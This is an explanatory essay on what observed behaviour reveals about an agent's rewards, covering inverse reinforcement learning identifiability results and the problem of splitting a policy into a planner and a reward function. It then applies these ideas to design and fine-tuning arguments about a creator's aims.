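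Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an observer knows two policies for the same reward function, under different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, then at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. If none fits, the assumptions are wrong. The two environments may have the same states and actions, as long as the actions lead to different states. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

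The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, a reward function for nine squares and four moves has 324 numbers (9 × 4 × 9), and two policies determine at most 54 of them.

Perfectly rational agents reveal less about their objectives, because an observer sees only which option they prefer. Changing the circumstances can still narrow the possible objectives. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ can take 1 unit now or wait two steps for a prize of x units, which is worth γ²x to it now.

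With γ = 0.5, the agent takes the 1 unit, so 0.25x is at most 1 and x is at most 4. With γ = 0.9, it waits, so 0.81x is at least 1 and x is at least about 1.23. The prize is therefore worth between about 1.23 and 4 units. Testing a third discount factor, γ = 0.7, would narrow the range again by showing which side of 1 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.04, the prize is on.

An observer can rarely change how patient an agent is, but can often change how long it has to wait. If an agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 waits two steps for a prize worth x units instead of taking 1 unit immediately, then 0.81x is at least 1. If it refuses to wait ten steps, then 0.35x is at most 1. The prize is therefore worth between about 1.23 and 2.87 units.

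If the agent is noisy, with λ = 1, observing it at one discount factor is enough to find the prize's value, x. Suppose it waits 60 percent of the time when γ = 0.9. Then 0.81x − 1 must equal log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, so x is about 1.74 units. The observer can check this by changing γ to 0.5, where the agent should wait about 36 percent of the time.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about noisy agents, because the observer already knew that taking the money brings exactly 1 unit and that nothing else matters to the agent while it waits. Economists often make a similar assumption by fixing the reward for one action in every state, which Kang calls an anchor action. On the floor of nine squares, this would supply the nine missing numbers, and the inferred rewards would be only as accurate as those numbers.

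### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An observer may not need to choose between two reward functions if both give the same answer to the question at hand. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalized this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group reward functions that would produce the same data of a given kind, and separately group those that would give the same answer for a given use. The data are sufficient for that use if reward functions that would produce the same data always give the same answer.

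Their results and those in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cover the most common kinds of data. The table assumes unlimited data and an environment that stays the same.

| What the observer sees | Enough to find the best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Every action that a perfectly rational agent considers best, in every state | Yes | Usually not |
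| The whole policy of a noisy agent | Yes | Yes |
| A noisy judge's choices between pairs of complete paths | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect judge's choices between pairs of complete paths | Not always, if actions have chance results | Not always |

A noisy agent can reveal more about its objectives than a perfect one. A perfect judge who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't reveal which gap in value is larger. A noisy judge who picks A over B 55 percent of the time and B over C 99 percent of the time shows that the second gap is much larger. This works only because the judge makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and because the observer knows exactly how the mistakes depend on the stakes. An agent that pressed a random button one time in ten, regardless of the stakes, would reveal no more than a perfect agent.

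For a noisy agent, two kinds of ambiguity remain: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an agent presses a button that tosses a fair coin. It may value heads at 10 and tails at 0, or value both at 5. Either way, a press is worth 5 on average, so the agent presses equally often. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the agent cares about heads, and it would affect behavior if the coin were biased.

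Skalse and Abate draw a similar distinction between uses of inverse reinforcement learning. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver only needs the copying to work, but someone who wants to understand the driver's motives needs to know what the driver really wants. People who ask about a creator's values usually want to understand its motives, so they may be arguing about the same ambiguities that an engineer can ignore.

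### Choosing what to observe

Different environments reveal different things about an agent, so an observer who can choose between them should choose with care. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one grid leaves more reward functions possible than the other. A learner taught only in this less informative grid can fail in the other, while a learner taught in the more informative grid can succeed in both. A grid is more informative when its possible paths differ more in the features they contain.

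Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing the environments in which to observe an expert. The observer has a list of environments and can ask the expert to perform the same task in any of them. The observer first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most information about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and that affect behavior in at least one environment on the list.

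Villin and colleagues measure success by how much worse than the expert someone would do by following the inferred reward function, in the environment on the list where this loss is largest. They proved that the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to do equally well.

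They assume the observer knows which features of the world could matter to the expert and has to learn only how much weight the expert gives each one. They also assume the observer knows how noisy the expert is, although a wrong estimate makes the results worse without ruining them. If a feature has no effect on what the expert does in any environment on the list, more demonstrations won't help the observer learn its weight.

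Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise found that the squared error in the inferred weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error counts only differences that affect behavior, so it can reach zero while several objectives still fit the demonstrations.

The observer doesn't always have to identify the agent's reward function to find a useful one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee a reward function that works in other environments, even if it isn't the agent's own.

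Other agents can also be part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to an opponent's strategy. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce the same responses to any strategy the opponent might use. Watching the player face one fixed strategy is often not enough, because someone who always plays cautiously against an aggressive opponent might exploit a timid one or be cautious with everyone.

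Someone testing an AI system can usually vary the tests and the other agents it meets, but people arguing about the maker of the universe can observe only one universe and can't vary its laws of nature.

### How much a single outcome reveals

Someone who watches a perfectly rational agent sees its choices only in the states it visits. Skalse and colleagues proved that the rewards in other states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the agent to leave its path.

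Suppose reaching the plant would also end the robot's task, and nobody knows how much the plant is worth to the robot. The other rewards are as before, but without discounting. The robot goes straight from S to the cup, earning 8. The plant is four moves away, so going there would have earned the plant's worth minus 4. The trip therefore shows that the plant is worth at most 12. It might be worth 11, which is more than the cup, or −1,000.

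The observer would learn more from the rest of the policy. From the middle of the top row, the plant is one move away and the cup is three. If the robot went to the cup even from there, the plant would be worth at most 8. If it went to the plant from there but to the cup from the center of the floor, where both are two moves away, the plant would be worth between 8 and 10. The trip from S doesn't show what the robot would do in either square. The observer hasn't seen the robot choose a move in five of the squares. With four possible moves in each, 1,024 policies fit the trip.

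An observer who finds the robot at the cup but didn't see it arrive knows even less. The robot may have started there and never had a choice, in which case its objective could place any value on the plant. Similarly, to infer what the maker of a finished world wanted, an observer needs to know what else the maker could have made and what the maker would have had to give up to make it.

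## Allowing for mistakes, false beliefs and side effects

An agent's behavior is evidence of what it wants only if the two are connected. The results about rational and noisy agents depend on a simple connection, in which the agent either takes the best action or errs in a way that the observer understands. Real agents also forget things, plan badly, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs. An observer who assumed that a chess player was perfectly rational, and then saw him walk into checkmate, would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

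### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer can infer about an agent without assuming anything about how rational it is. They divide the agent into a reward function, R, which represents what it wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Formally, p maps reward functions to policies, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

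"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and its environment, and so can predict everything it will do. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. But every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

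The robot that goes right twice, from S to the cup, may want the cup and plan well. Or it may want the plant and have a broken planner that sends it to the cup regardless. Swapping the cup and the plant, or moving the robot to another floor, wouldn't show which is true, because a planner can also determine what the robot does there, whatever the robot wants. This problem is worse than the ambiguity about rational agents, which observers can often reduce by changing the environment.

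Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy at all, and call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The planner ignores the reward |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The action in π always has the highest reward |
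| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The action in π always has the lowest reward |

If the first pair is right, the robot has no preferences. If the second is right, every move gets it exactly what it wants, and if the third is right, every move is the worst it could make.

A Bayesian observer can't calculate the likelihood of a behavior given an objective without first assigning probabilities to planners. Suppose a robot is equally likely to love a cup or hate it, and its planner has a 0.9 chance of working properly and a 0.1 chance of being reversed, which would make the robot head for whatever it hates. If the robot goes to the cup, that behavior has a likelihood of 0.9 if it loves the cup and 0.1 if it hates it, so the probability that it loves the cup rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But that 0.9 is just the observer's initial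 confidence that the planner works. An observer who thought a reversed planner was as likely as a working one would stay at 0.5, even after a thousand trips to the cup.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper who doesn't know the reward function. Whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

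### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

The degenerate pairs seem contrived, so a sensible observer might prefer a simpler explanation. This preference, known as Occam's razor, helps with many similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

They first show that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so adding one short instruction to any program for the pair gives a program for the policy. They then show that a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the reward function for the greedy planner only has to check whether an action matches the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation of the policy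 can be.

A realistic explanation of a person is probably more complex than a degenerate one, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full description of these people's planners would have to explain why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how strong it was in each person. Their behavior doesn't settle all of these details, since people disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. If they are right, an observer who prefers simple explanations will prefer a degenerate one.

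Excluding the degenerate pairs would still leave a pair that reverses everything the agent wants. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy, and a programmer can turn one pair into the other by adding two minus signs. For example, a mother who loves her children and looks after them well behaves like one who wants them to suffer but always does the opposite of what would make them suffer.

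Those minus signs can make the reversed explanation less probable by lengthening its program. If each additional bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, ten more bits make it about a thousand times less probable. But the number of bits each explanation takes depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed one is shorter.

The argument depends on the language used to measure complexity. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of a person is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Switching languages changes any object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out simple steps such as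 flipping a sign or rewarding whatever the policy does. Ordinary programming languages qualify, although there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable". An observer could avoid the results by using a language that favors sensible explanations, but designing it would require already knowing which explanations are sensible.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest could still meet that requirement.

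### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. They propose building these into any method for inferring what people want. A normative assumption may be about which reward functions are likely or about what counts as roughly rational. One example is that people don't consistently do the opposite of what they want.

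They illustrate the idea with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may have the exact opposite objective of losing to him, because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him.

How Alice made her decision would tell us what she wanted. If she went by the cards, she thought she would probably win, so she wanted the money. If she went by Bob's confidence, she thought she would probably lose, so she wanted him to win. An observer who could read her mind like a computer program might see which she did, but would still have to know what the parts of the program meant, since a variable named "chance of winning" might stand for something else. We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting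 that would also require normative assumptions.

### A dam that floods a village

Suppose a new dam floods a village. The builder may have wanted to destroy the village, may have accepted its destruction as a side effect of generating electricity, or may have miscalculated how far the water would rise. The table gives an example of each, in which the electricity is worth 10 units to the builder.

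| Builder | Value of the flood to the builder | Probability of a flood, according to the builder | Expected value of the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the flood | +5 | 1 | 15 |
| Accepted it as a side effect | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| Miscalculated | −50 | 0.01 | 9.5 |

All three go ahead, since not building is worth 0. An observer who assumes that the builder foresaw the flood will conclude that the builder valued saving the village at less than 10 units. That conclusion is wrong for the builder who miscalculated, who valued it at 50.

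Finding out what the builder did, or would have done, in slightly different circumstances can help to separate the explanations.

| Circumstance | Wanted the flood | Accepted it | Miscalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer warns that the water will reach the village | Builds anyway | Builds anyway | Cancels the dam if the warning is convincing |
| Another site would spare the village and cost 1 unit more | Refuses it | Takes it | Refuses it, since the risk seems to cost only 0.5 |
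| The water stops just short of the village | Raises the dam | Is relieved | Sees nothing unusual |
| After the flood, 20 units would pay for draining the reservoir and restoring the village | Leaves it full | Leaves it full | Drains it |

The third row is the best test of whether the flood was a goal or a side effect. Someone who wanted the flood would try again if it didn't happen, while someone who only accepted it would have no reason to.

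A single fact rarely settles what a builder intended. Suppose an observer starts with probabilities of 0.01 that the builder wanted the flood, 0.29 that the builder accepted it and 0.70 that the builder miscalculated. The observer then finds an engineer's warning in the builder's files. If the probability of receiving such a warning and building anyway is 0.5 for a builder who wanted the flood, 0.5 for one who accepted it and 0.05 for one who miscalculated, the new probabilities are about 0.03, 0.78 and 0.19, so acceptance now looks like the best explanation.

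Next, the observer learns that the builder turned down the safer site. If the likelihoods of that choice are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.33 and 0.56. Miscalculation is again the most probable explanation, because a builder who had dismissed the warning would have seen little reason to pay for another site.

All these likelihoods assume that the builder plans sensibly. They would not work for a builder with a reversed planner, who might raise the dam to save the village. If the creator knows everything, it cannot have miscalculated, so the observer only has to compare the other two explanations. Whether the creator could have used another site then depends on how powerful it is.

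### When the model of behavior is slightly wrong

In practice, observers choose a model of how an agent's behavior depends on its reward function and hope that the model is close enough. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model do little harm. If the observer thinks a noisy agent is twice as noisy as it is, the inferred rewards will be twice as large as the real ones, but they will still rank all policies correctly. Models that assume a perfectly rational agent are not robust to any errors.

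Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0, when it ranks all policies correctly, to 1, when it ranks them in reverse. They prove that if the observer is even very slightly wrong about the agent's discount factor or environment, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the level at which the inferred and true reward functions are nearly unrelated. This holds for all the usual models of rational and noisy agents.

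Potential shaping helps to explain why a small mistake about the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 is rewarded for getting the cup, and going straight there is worth 7.1. A second robot has the same discount factor, but its reward function also gives the square between S and the cup a potential of 8,000. It gets 7,199 for entering that square and −7,991 for going on to the cup. The straight route is still worth 7,199 − 0.9 × 7,991 = 7.1, and the two robots behave identically everywhere.

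An observer who thinks that both discount factors are 0.91 will draw the same conclusion about both robots. But with that discount factor, the second robot's reward function would make the straight route worth 7,199 − 0.91 × 7,991, or about −72.8, so the robot would do better to go around the square. Under the first robot's reward function, the straight route would still be better. Since the best route differs between the two reward functions, the observer's conclusion must be wrong about at least one of the robots.

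Few real agents would gain thousands of units of reward by entering a square and lose thousands by leaving it. The theorem describes the worst case, and an observer who gives such rewards a low prior probability may do much better. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of behavior can cause large errors but more accurate models reduce them.

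The result about environments applies to agents with false beliefs. The builder who miscalculated planned for a valley in which the water would stop short of the village, so an observer who assumes the builder knew the real valley is using the wrong environment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. This would happen with the pedestrians who wrongly believed that a favorite place was closed.

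Small errors in measuring behavior can also be serious. An agent that barely cares which of two doors it uses might go left 50.1 percent of the time if it prefers the left door and 49.9 percent if it prefers the right. An observer who is off by 0.2 percentage points could infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous model of behavior avoids this problem. They add that it may arise only for agents that are almost indifferent to everything, which they consider unlikely.

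### Agents that change their minds about the future

Most models of behavior assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Much research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, where k measures impatience, so the value falls quickly over the first steps of delay and more slowly over later ones.

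*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that 30. Going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

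What the person does depends on how they deal with this change of mind. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same reward function and discounting. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have trouble explaining the naive person's behavior, and might wrongly conclude that this person enjoys paying for a gym membership.

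Knowing exactly how the agent discounts and deals with its changes of mind isn't enough to determine what it values. Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly any environment where every task must end, even unlimited data can fit reward functions that imply different best actions if the agent discounted differently. A well-meaning friend who watches the naive person may therefore be unable to tell what would be best for that person if they were more patient.

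### Learning from imperfect agents

Some mistakes are temporary because the agent is still learning what it likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents, for example a viewer who tries several genres of movie before settling on thrillers. Suppose an observer knows only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. Over time, the observer loses at most about as much from these guesses as the viewer loses while learning.

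But the observer can't find out how much better thrillers are than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that whatever method the observer uses, there are learners for which the average error never shrinks to zero. The observer can recover the sizes of the rewards, apart from a constant, if the viewer chooses noisily and comes to estimate the rewards accurately. Mistakes are informative when they depend on how much is at stake, as with agents that already know what they like.

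Another approach is to combine evidence from several agents that share an objective but make different mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer sets a limit on how far each agent's behavior can fall short of the best possible, and excludes any reward function under which the agent would exceed that limit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that if the agents' experience is varied enough, the observer can exclude every reward function that gets the best behavior wrong, even if none of the agents behaves optimally.

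One test of the method used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each agent knew about only one portal. The test measured how far the behavior that was best under the inferred rewards fell short, with 0 being a perfect result. The average shortfall fell from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with all twenty. With a standard method that treats the agents as noisy, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever the agents do often, including their shared mistakes.

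The limits serve as normative assumptions, because they specify how bad each planner can be. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

If an agent may have false beliefs, the observer has to infer those beliefs as well as the reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, behavior alone can't determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. On the floor of nine squares, the robot's policy already contained too few numbers to determine the rewards. The observer would now also have to infer a discount factor and 288 probabilities for where the robot thinks each move leads.

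Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations. They can then estimate the beliefs from data about the world and use behavior to infer the rewards. An observer who made this assumption about the dam would rule out miscalculation before looking at any evidence.

Researchers can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. The review describes a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. This works for tennis because professionals clearly want to win.

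Other researchers infer goals and beliefs together by holding the planner fixed. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) models people who can explore a game themselves or pay to watch other players. The model calculates probabilities for combinations of goals and beliefs that the other players might have. It excludes a reversed planner by assuming that those players plan well, apart from some noise. The researchers set the amount of noise in advance and did not fit it to the participants' behavior.

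Some ambiguity between beliefs and goals remains even with a fixed planner. *MetaMind* (2026) acknowledges this in describing a system that makes such inferences about other agents. Evidence about what an agent has seen can reduce the ambiguity. The method in *Who Knows What* (2026) separately records what each agent could have perceived, so it can identify an action as sensible given a false belief. In the dam example, an observer could do the same by finding out which maps and warnings the builder had read.

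## Justifying assumptions about what a creator would want

A claim about what a creator would want is an auxiliary assumption, an extra claim that a hypothesis needs before it predicts anything. Long experience of people supports assumptions about how a tennis player or a dam builder thinks. Nobody has such experience of creators of worlds, so anyone who says what one would want has to give some other reason.

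Philosophers have closely examined assumptions about what a creator would want in the dispute over the design argument, which infers an intelligent designer from features of the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* traces the argument's history. In 1802 William Paley imagined finding a stone and a watch. He reasoned that the stone might always have lain there, but somebody must have designed the watch, because it would not keep time if its parts were shaped or arranged differently. Paley thought that living things, with organs such as the eye, show the same sign of design to a far greater degree. Hume had already attacked a simpler version, which compared the world to a machine. He argued that even if the comparison held, several gods might have made the world together, as many men build a ship.

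### Sober's comparison of likelihoods

The American philosopher Elliott Sober thinks the design argument works best as a comparison of likelihoods. In the version from his book *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), as summarized by the philosopher Michael Sudduth, the eye favors design over chance if the eye is more probable given design than given chance. Sober leaves out prior probabilities because he sees no objective way to assign them to design or its rivals.

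That makes the conclusion modest, since evidence can favor a hypothesis that remains very improbable. Chance is also a weak alternative to design. Natural selection preserves small useful changes and builds on them, so the eye may be more probable given evolution than given design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about the panda's "thumb", a spur of bone at the wrist that the panda uses to strip bamboo. Gould thought the thumb's inefficiency would be surprising if an intelligent designer had made it, but not if it had evolved.

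Sober rejects both Paley's and Gould's arguments because, he thinks, each relies on an assumption about what a designer would want that has no independent support. Paley assumed that a designer would want eyes like ours, and Gould assumed that a designer would want the panda to have a better thumb. The hypothesis that a designer made the eye doesn't give the eye any particular probability until someone adds what the designer wanted and was able to do. It predicts vertebrate eyes perfectly if the designer wanted exactly those eyes, but our observations refute it if the designer wanted everything to be purple.

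Evolution needs auxiliary assumptions too, for instance about which traits selection acts on and what constrains it. Sober objects to assumptions whose support depends on already believing one of the competing hypotheses, or on the observation those hypotheses are supposed to explain. Biologists can study selection in living populations without first deciding how the eye arose, but nobody can study the designer's wishes apart from the things it supposedly made. Sober thinks this is still a problem if the designer is an all-knowing, all-powerful and good God.

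Sudduth finds the same gap in arguments for life after death. A medium's message is evidence of survival only if we assume something about what the dead would want to say and could communicate, and Sudduth thinks nobody can test those assumptions independently.

### Choosing the aims to fit the evidence

Suppose ten coins lie in a row on a wall, showing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, tails. This is one of 1,024 possible sequences.

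| Explanation | Probability of exactly this row |
|---|---|
| The coins landed at random | 1/1,024 |
| Somebody arranged them and wanted ten heads | 0 |
| Somebody arranged them and wanted this row | 1 |
| The wind turned them, in gusts that were bound to leave this row | 1 |

Anyone who believes that someone arranged the coins can give the observed row a likelihood of 1 by assuming the arranger wanted exactly that row, and could have done the same for any other row. Someone who believes the wind moved the coins can likewise assume gusts that would produce the row. Both explanations then give the row the same likelihood, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

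Adding the assumption that an arranger wanted this particular row lowers the prior probability. If an observer gives 0.5 to an arranger and 0.5 to chance, and has no idea which of the 1,024 rows an arranger would want, each row is equally likely to be the wanted one. The prior probability of an arranger who wanted this row is then only 0.5 ÷ 1,024. This low prior cancels the advantage of the perfect likelihood, so the probability that somebody arranged the coins stays at 0.5.

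Ten heads in a row, by contrast, would be strong evidence of an arranger if the observer had watched people arrange coins and found that one in ten chose all heads. The row would then be about 102 times as probable given an arranger as given chance, and the probability of an arranger would rise to 0.99. This inference depends on the observer's knowledge of people. Card players rely on similar knowledge when they suspect a dealer who gets three royal flushes in a row. Any other three specific hands would be just as improbable by chance, but players know which hands a cheat would want.

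### A find of unknown purpose

*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (Boudry and Leuridan, 2011) replies that Sober's rule is too strict, because it would also forbid some everyday reasoning that is clearly sound. People can often tell that somebody made an unfamiliar object even when they don't know what it was for. They could not do this if they had to establish the maker's aim first.

An archaeologist digs up a stone disc with five evenly spaced holes. It might be a loom weight, a game piece or something nobody has thought of. She estimates how likely each purpose is and how often a maker with that purpose would produce such a disc.

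| Purpose, if somebody made it | Prior | Probability of such a disc | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loom weight | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.56 |
| Game piece | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

The probability of such a disc, averaged over the purposes, is 0.0018. If the probability that water and burrowing animals would produce one is one in a million, the disc is 1,800 times as probable given a maker as given natural causes. The archaeologist can be confident that somebody made it, but her opinion about its purpose has hardly changed. She needs other evidence of its purpose, such as thread wear around the holes or the remains of a loom nearby.

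Boudry and Leuridan are therefore right that an observer doesn't have to know the maker's specific aim. But the archaeologist does not break Sober's rule as Sudduth states it. She knows from other digs, independently of the disc, that people lived there, could drill stone and liked regular patterns. The rule would exclude her inference only if it required independent support for one specific aim.

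A disc on Mars would be a harder case, because the archaeologist could not directly apply her experience of human makers. She would have to rely on weaker assumptions, such as that any toolmaker will often find regular shapes useful. Physics and the variety of human tools give those assumptions some support, but much less than she had for her assumptions about human makers. As Sober puts it, the less a supposed designer resembles humans, the less we know about how to infer design.

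The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead allows design inferences only where we already have strong reason to believe in agents who could have produced the object. Archaeologists have such a reason on Earth, but people arguing for God do not, since God's existence is what they are trying to establish. This seems too strong as an absolute requirement, because it would prevent anyone from discovering a new kind of agent from something it had made, however striking the object was.

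Boudry and Leuridan think the design argument is testable but fails because it conflicts with the evidence and does badly on unification, which means explaining many facts with the same few principles. Evolution explains the panda's thumb and many other makeshift organs by one process, in which selection modifies what ancestors already had. A believer in design can explain each organ too, but only by attributing another wish to the creator. If ten organs each required a separate wish with a probability of one half, all ten wishes together would have a probability of 1/1,024, as with the coins.

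On this view, Gould was entitled to argue from the panda's thumb, and Boudry and Leuridan also defend arguments from evil against Sober's criticism. Their position is riskier for believers in design than Sober's, because a testable hypothesis can turn out to be false. But it doesn't explain how anyone knows that a designer would have wanted a better thumb. Gould's assumption is reasonable if the designer resembles a competent human engineer, but a defender of design can deny the resemblance.

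### Fine-tuning and the value of life

Paley's successors argue from physics instead of the eye. Schnall (2009) writes in *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument* that several apparently independent physical constants have just the values that allow intelligent life, and that slightly different values would have made it impossible. Natural selection can't easily explain this, because it acts only on living things. Proponents of the fine-tuning argument conclude that the constants are evidence of a designer.

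*Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* (Donahue, 2024) starts from Luke Barnes's estimate that, without God, the probability of a universe with suitable constants was 1 in 10¹³⁶. That estimate alone does not support the existence of God, because the constants might be just as improbable if God exists. A creator might have preferred a universe with a single iron atom, or an empty one.

Some defenders answer that it is absurd to assign a probability as low as 1 in 10¹³⁶ to anything God might want. Donahue disagrees, arguing that a particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win by chance, but God's existence doesn't make it more likely to win unless there is some reason to think God wants it to.

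Barnes suggests counting a designer's possible reasons for making a universe. If there are n reasons and one is to bring about life, the probability of a universe with life is at least 1/n, and he sees no reason to think that n is anywhere near 10¹³⁶. But Donahue thinks the list of reasons is endless, because any set of constants is fine-tuned for something, even if only having exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons, and a designer might want that.

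Another shortcut is to test the hypothesis "there is a God who wanted life" instead of "there is a God". Its supporters point out that detectives propose that Smith murdered Charles, not merely that Smith did something at the scene. Life then has a likelihood of 1, but the prior must now include the assumption that God wanted life, as in the coin example. A detective can estimate how often people like Smith commit murder, but the skeptic says nobody can estimate how often gods want life.

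The most promising defense gives an independent reason why a creator would want intelligent creatures. They are valuable, and a good God would care about what is valuable, so it is not absurdly improbable that a good God would make a universe where they can live. This reason is based on a view about what is good and doesn't refer to the constants, so it could satisfy Sober's rule, unlike "the designer wanted our kind of eye". Donahue thinks this reason helps even if the hypothesis is only that some mind designed the universe.

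The probability can also be very small. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that anything is objectively valuable and, if so, a one in a billion chance that a designer would make a universe with life. The probability of both is 1 in 10¹⁸, which is still 10¹¹⁸ times as high as Barnes's figure. The argument can therefore work despite a great deal of doubt about God's aims, but it still needs some grounds for assigning a probability.

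Critics have attacked the step from the value of life to the constants in several ways:

- A designer who isn't good by definition might care nothing for value and simply like iron atoms. Donahue replies that if astronomers found the first thousand digits of π in the radiation left over from the Big Bang, they would infer a mind without first ruling out minds that are indifferent to mathematics. He admits that he can't fully explain why this is reasonable.
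- If God's value is infinite, adding creatures doesn't increase the total, which seems to remove the reason to create them. Donahue answers that God might create people for their own sake.
- God could have made minds without bodies, or laws of nature under which two electrons could think and fall in love. Neither would require fine-tuned constants. Donahue concedes that he can't say how probable it is that God would choose physical life. He compares the objection to a defense lawyer who dismisses his client's fingerprint on a gun because nobody could have predicted its exact position.

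The last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, and the fingerprint doesn't dispose of it.

A murderer who fires a gun has to hold it, so a print is likely somewhere on it, whereas a God who wants minds doesn't have to use physics at all. Metcalf (2022), in *Against Indifference Objections to the Fine-Tuning Argument*, considers a related objection, that God should be indifferent between certain features of the universe and their opposites, which would make those features surprising even if God exists. Metcalf argues that such objections fail and that the features are more surprising if atheism is true.

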